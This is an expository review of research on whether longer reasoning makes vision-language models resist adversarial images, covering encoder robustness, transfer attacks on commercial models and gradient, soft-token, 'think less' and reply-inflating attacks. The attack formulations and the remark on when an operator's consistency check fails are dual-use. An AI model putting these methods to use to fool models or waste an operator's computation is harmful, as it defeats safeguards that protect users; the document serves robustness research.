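In the experiments on chain-of-thought prompting, the assistants reasoned because they were prompted or lightly fine-tuned to do so. Since late 2024, AI companies have trained models to reason with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct. Such a model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the operator can often set how many. The computation a model uses to produce an answer is called inference-time computation. If more of it made models harder to fool, an operator could defend a model without changing it.

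### Old images, more computation

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found that many text attacks on the company's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, succeeded less often the longer the models reasoned. In many cases the success rate approached zero.

The image experiments used o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, to classify photographs with the class labels given in the prompt. The first set of photographs, ImageNet-A, contains unaltered images that classifiers tend to get wrong. The second, Attack-Bard, contains 200 photographs altered by up to 16/255. Its creators computed the changes in 2023 on a group of stand-in models, so that the images would also fool Google's assistant Bard. The third set contains the clean originals of the Attack-Bard photographs.

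Accuracy generally rose with more computation on all three sets, but the attack on the altered photographs remained effective. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), its success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation shown, a relative reduction of about 15%. Some of this gain probably comes from better classification in general, since accuracy on clean photographs also improved.

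The images in this test were older than o1-v, so the attack wasn't adapted to the model. Zaremba and colleagues didn't vary the attacker's effort either, although they did in most of their text experiments. A competent attack computed on o1-v itself should succeed at least as often, so 39% is a lower limit on the attack's success rate for this budget. The image tests were also the only ones in which the researchers used special prompting to focus the model on robustness.

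### What reasoning can recover

A possible reason for the difference between text and images is that the model reasons about visual tokens, which the attack has already corrupted. Write z for the visual tokens, t for the prompt, r for everything the model writes and y for the correct answer. If the picture reaches the language model only through z, then

I(y; r | t) ≤ I(y; z | t)

Here the mutual information I(y; r | t) measures how much r reveals about y to someone who already knows t. The formula is a case of the data-processing inequality. The reasoning, however long, can't contain more evidence from the picture than the visual tokens do.

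Reasoning can still help when z contains evidence that a quick answer would miss. Suppose the visual tokens for an altered photograph of a water bird contain traces of feathers along with strong signs of a human swimmer. A model that lists the features it detects may find that they conflict, and can then lower its confidence or request another picture. It can identify the bird only if z retains enough information about it.

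McDonald and colleagues tested an extreme case of this limit. They had three versions of LLaVA describe the Attack-Bard pictures, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a class for each picture from the description alone. Ordinary LLaVA described an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Claude answered "seashore" both with little reasoning and with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens. Over the whole set, more reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy with ordinary LLaVA's descriptions.

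The most robust LLaVA described the coot as a black bird, possibly a duck. Given that description, Claude chose the wrong bird when it reasoned little and the right one when it reasoned more. A one-sentence description loses far more information than visual tokens do, so a model that reasons directly about the tokens should do somewhat better than Claude.

Long reasoning could also make a model rely less on the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* cites earlier findings that long chains of thought shift attention from the image to the text. This shift would protect an answer that the text contains, but not one that only the image can provide.

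A model that crops the picture and encodes it again gets new visual tokens, so it is no longer limited by the first ones. But the crop still contains the attacker's changes, as in the experiments with close-ups.

### Ordinary and robust encoders

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the components of the attacked data are closer to the model's training data. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, or RICH. It predicts that models which are already robust gain the most from reasoning.

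The test compared three versions of LLaVA-1.5. One has the ordinary CLIP encoder. Another has the FARE encoder, retrained on images altered by up to 2/255. The third, Delta2, has an encoder trained from scratch on altered images from the web and their captions, and its language model also learned to follow instructions with altered images. Both stages of Delta2's training used alterations of up to 8/255.

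The researchers asked these models and two much larger ones to classify the Attack-Bard pictures, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The LLaVA models chose from 30 classes and the larger models from 1,000. The table shows the percentage of pictures classified correctly without and with reasoning, and the percentage of mistakes that reasoning removed.

| | Clean | Altered | Mistakes removed, clean | Mistakes removed, altered |
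|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary encoder | 69.5 / 82.0 | 38.0 / 44.5 | 41 | 10 |
| LLaVA, FARE | 61.5 / 71.0 | 56.0 / 65.5 | 25 | 22 |
| LLaVA, Delta2 | 62.0 / 72.5 | 62.0 / 73.0 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 / 68.5 | 27.0 / 27.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 / 67.5 | 13.0 / 18.0 | 24 | 6 |

With an ordinary encoder, reasoning removed far fewer mistakes on adversarial images than on clean ones, and this gap was no smaller for the larger models. With a robust encoder, reasoning helped about equally on both.

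McDonald and colleagues base their conclusion on significance tests, which are less convincing. They report a benefit on altered pictures for FARE, which gained 9.5 points, but not for ordinary LLaVA, which gained 6.5, because only FARE's gain met their strict significance threshold of 0.01. The two gains differ by three points, or six pictures out of 200.

Delta2 also got the same score on clean and altered pictures when it didn't reason, so the attack apparently had no effect on it. With no damage to counteract, reasoning brought its usual gain. The encoder made the model robust here, but it also made it less accurate on clean pictures, where ordinary LLaVA with reasoning scored about ten points higher than either robust version.

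### A reasoning model with a hardened encoder

Those five models reasoned only because of the prompt. McDonald and colleagues also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open model trained to reason at length with reinforcement learning. They made it reason for a fixed number of tokens and then answer immediately. Reasoning for thousands of tokens produced significant gains on Attack-Bard only after the researchers had retrained the model's image encoder with the FARE method.

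One picture shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. In 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

The results for different training budgets complicate the hypothesis that more robust models gain more from longer reasoning. Encoders retrained with a smaller budget, such as 4/255, gave higher accuracy on altered pictures when the model barely reasoned, but longer reasoning improved it less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible improvement. Robustness may therefore be necessary for reasoning to help, but more of it may not always make reasoning more useful.

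The researchers highlight results from a version of the model saved halfway through training with a budget of 12/255. If they picked that version for its score on the same 200 pictures, its gain from reasoning is probably somewhat overstated.

Like o1-v, InternVL faced only ready-made pictures. The attack had optimised them for neither its encoder nor its reasoning.

### Gradient attacks without reasoning

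McDonald and colleagues ran attacks with full access to the model, but only on the three LLaVA versions, which have no training in long reasoning. They made the prompt longer instead of having the models reason. In one case, they asked about the shape of a soccer ball and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. They then repeated K times in the text that the picture showed a round soccer ball, while the attacker tried to make the model answer "Cube".

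The next table shows the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, over 12 tests on the colour, shape and texture of objects in four pictures.

| | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE, 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Ordinary encoder, 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE, 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
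| Delta2, 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack on Delta2 never succeeded within the 100-step limit. Robust models gained more from the added text, as the hypothesis predicts. But the added text contains the answer, so this experiment has the same problem as putting a description of the object into the prompt.

The first statement also had the largest effect. For Delta2, it added about 25 steps, while the next four together added about 12. Each average had a standard error of eight to ten steps. This is weak evidence that extra computation helped beyond the information in the text.

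The number of steps is also a doubtful measure, because an attack that takes 63 steps still succeeds. At 64/255, a quarter of the full pixel range, the attacker can also change what the picture shows. Successful attacks on Delta2 turned the ball into something like a cube, so "Cube" was no longer clearly wrong.

In another experiment, the prompt didn't give away the answer. A picture of baseball players contained an insulting sentence, and the attacker altered the pixels by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat it. In some runs, the prompt included an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. A higher loss means that the model was less likely to write the insult. After 300 steps of the attack, Delta2's loss was 21.1 with the instruction and 12.4 without it, while FARE's was 7.2 with it and 7.0 without. Ordinary LLaVA wrote the insult only when the prompt included the instruction.

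So an instruction can help a robust model resist an attack on the exact prompt. The size of the effect is uncertain because the attack may have been poorly tuned. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, its step size of 0.1 is larger than the whole budget of 16/255, so each step would move a pixel most of the way across its permitted range. With the instruction, Delta2's loss hardly changed between steps 100 and 300, which could mean that the model resisted or that the attack was stuck.

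### What robust encoders now achieve

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* finds that FARE's robustness is limited because its encoder has to stay compatible with the original CLIP. It instead uses an encoder trained on altered images and captions from the web, then trains LLaVA's projector and language model to work with that encoder.

The table gives average scores for captions (CIDEr) and questions (percent correct). The attack was based on that of Schlarmann and colleagues and used full access to the model and a budget of 8/255.

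| LLaVA's encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Web-trained robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with LLaVA also trained on altered images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The web-trained encoder beat FARE by 28 CIDEr points on captions and 11.7 percentage points on questions, but the attack still halved its accuracy on questions. Training the rest of LLaVA on altered images as well reduced this loss to about two fifths.

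That extra training failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average caption score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under attack fell to zero. The language model evidently couldn't learn to compensate for what the encoder had lost, even with training designed for this purpose. Longer reasoning alone seems unlikely to do better.

The researchers measured the damage by comparing the encoder's outputs for altered and clean pictures, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two outputs point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.53 for ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 for the robust model. Adding random noise to the altered picture before encoding raised CLIP's figure to 0.71, so some of the evidence missing from the first output was still in the pixels, and a second pass through the encoder could recover it.

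The study also repeated the prompt changes of Bhagwatkar and colleagues, such as adding random characters or a warning about a possible attack. Under the stronger attack, these changes barely improved the ordinary model's captions but helped the robust models more. This agrees with the results of McDonald and colleagues, although none of the changed prompts asked the model to reason.

### Commercial models in 2026

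*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of reasoning and ordinary answers. Its attack altered photographs and was meant to make commercial models describe a different target picture. The next table compares standard and "thinking" versions of three models on 1,000 pairs of photographs and targets. An attack counted as successful only if the similarity between the reply and the target reached 0.9.

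| | Success, standard | Success, thinking | Average similarity, standard | Average similarity, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 3.3% | 0.411 | 0.416 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 15.0% | 0.613 | 0.614 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.6% | 0.456 | 0.456 |

Reasoning made almost no difference to the average similarity. The success rates varied a little more, but in no consistent direction. But the models only had to describe the image, and a harder question might give them more chance to detect a contradiction.

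Newer models aren't reliably harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average of 66.7% across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for an earlier attack on the same five models.

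*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) is a partial exception. In its tests, the small GPT-5 models resisted the attack better than the small GPT-4.1 models. But the attack altered both the picture and its caption, and the two generations differ in much more than reasoning.

In all of these studies, the attackers computed the adversarial images on other models. The results show how well such images transfer to current commercial models, but not how robust these models would be if an attacker could compute gradients through them.

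### Attacking the reasoning model itself

In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked three reasoning models directly, using PGD with a budget of 4/255. The models, LVR, Monet and SkiLa, reason in a short series of vectors instead of words. All three build on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in text and served as the comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of visual questions, before and after the attack.

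| | V* | MMVP | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 / 8.7 | 72.7 / 10.9 | 56.0 / 18.3 |
| LVR | 72.0 / 0.3 | 70.7 / 3.3 | 62.0 / 11.3 |
| Monet | 70.0 / 3.3 | 68.7 / 3.8 | 59.0 / 8.7 |
| SkiLa | 73.0 / 6.3 | 68.7 / 1.8 | 55.0 / 5.0 |

The attack raised the probability of a wrong answer at the end of the question, just before the reasoning began. This was enough because the reasoning had little influence on the answer. When Chen and colleagues replaced the reasoning vectors with zeros, accuracy hardly changed.

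Qwen kept more accuracy on every set, but this doesn't show that reasoning in words is a good defence. An attack on the moment before the reasoning may work better against models whose reasoning has little effect, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B wasn't trained to reason for thousands of tokens. Random changes within the same small limit also lowered its MMStar score from 56% to 30%. That is a surprisingly large drop for random noise, so some of the damage may come from how the researchers ran the test.

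Zaremba and colleagues call for gradient attacks on images in future work, and their own text experiments offer a way to design one. They gave the attacker control of one or more input vectors, called soft tokens, and optimised these with gradients. Visual tokens are also input vectors, although an attacker can change them only indirectly, through the pixels. Applied to an image, the attack would be

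maximise log p(r, T | x + δ, t), averaged over samples of r, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where r is reasoning that the model wrote on an earlier run and T is the attacker's answer. The attack keeps the old reasoning probable and changes only what follows it. This would avoid the problem of outdated rationales that weakened the stop-reasoning attack.

More reasoning made soft-token attacks less successful on nearly all tasks, but attacks with enough unrestricted soft tokens almost always worked. In one example, a soft token made the model write "Answer: 42" after it had correctly solved a maths problem and reached 259. An operator could catch this mismatch by comparing the answer with the end of the reasoning, but that check would fail if an altered picture had misled the reasoning too.

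An attacker can also target the amount of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, in which a prompt gets the model to reason only briefly. It worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning is harder to handle. At most settings, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had reasoned longest than in typical ones, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops.

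*LingoLoop Attack* (2025) presents altered images, computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that make assistants write much longer replies. GPT-4o wrote 22.7% more words in response to these images than to images from an earlier attack of this kind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 30.6% more. An operator who allows more computation for each answer therefore also lets an attacker waste more of it.
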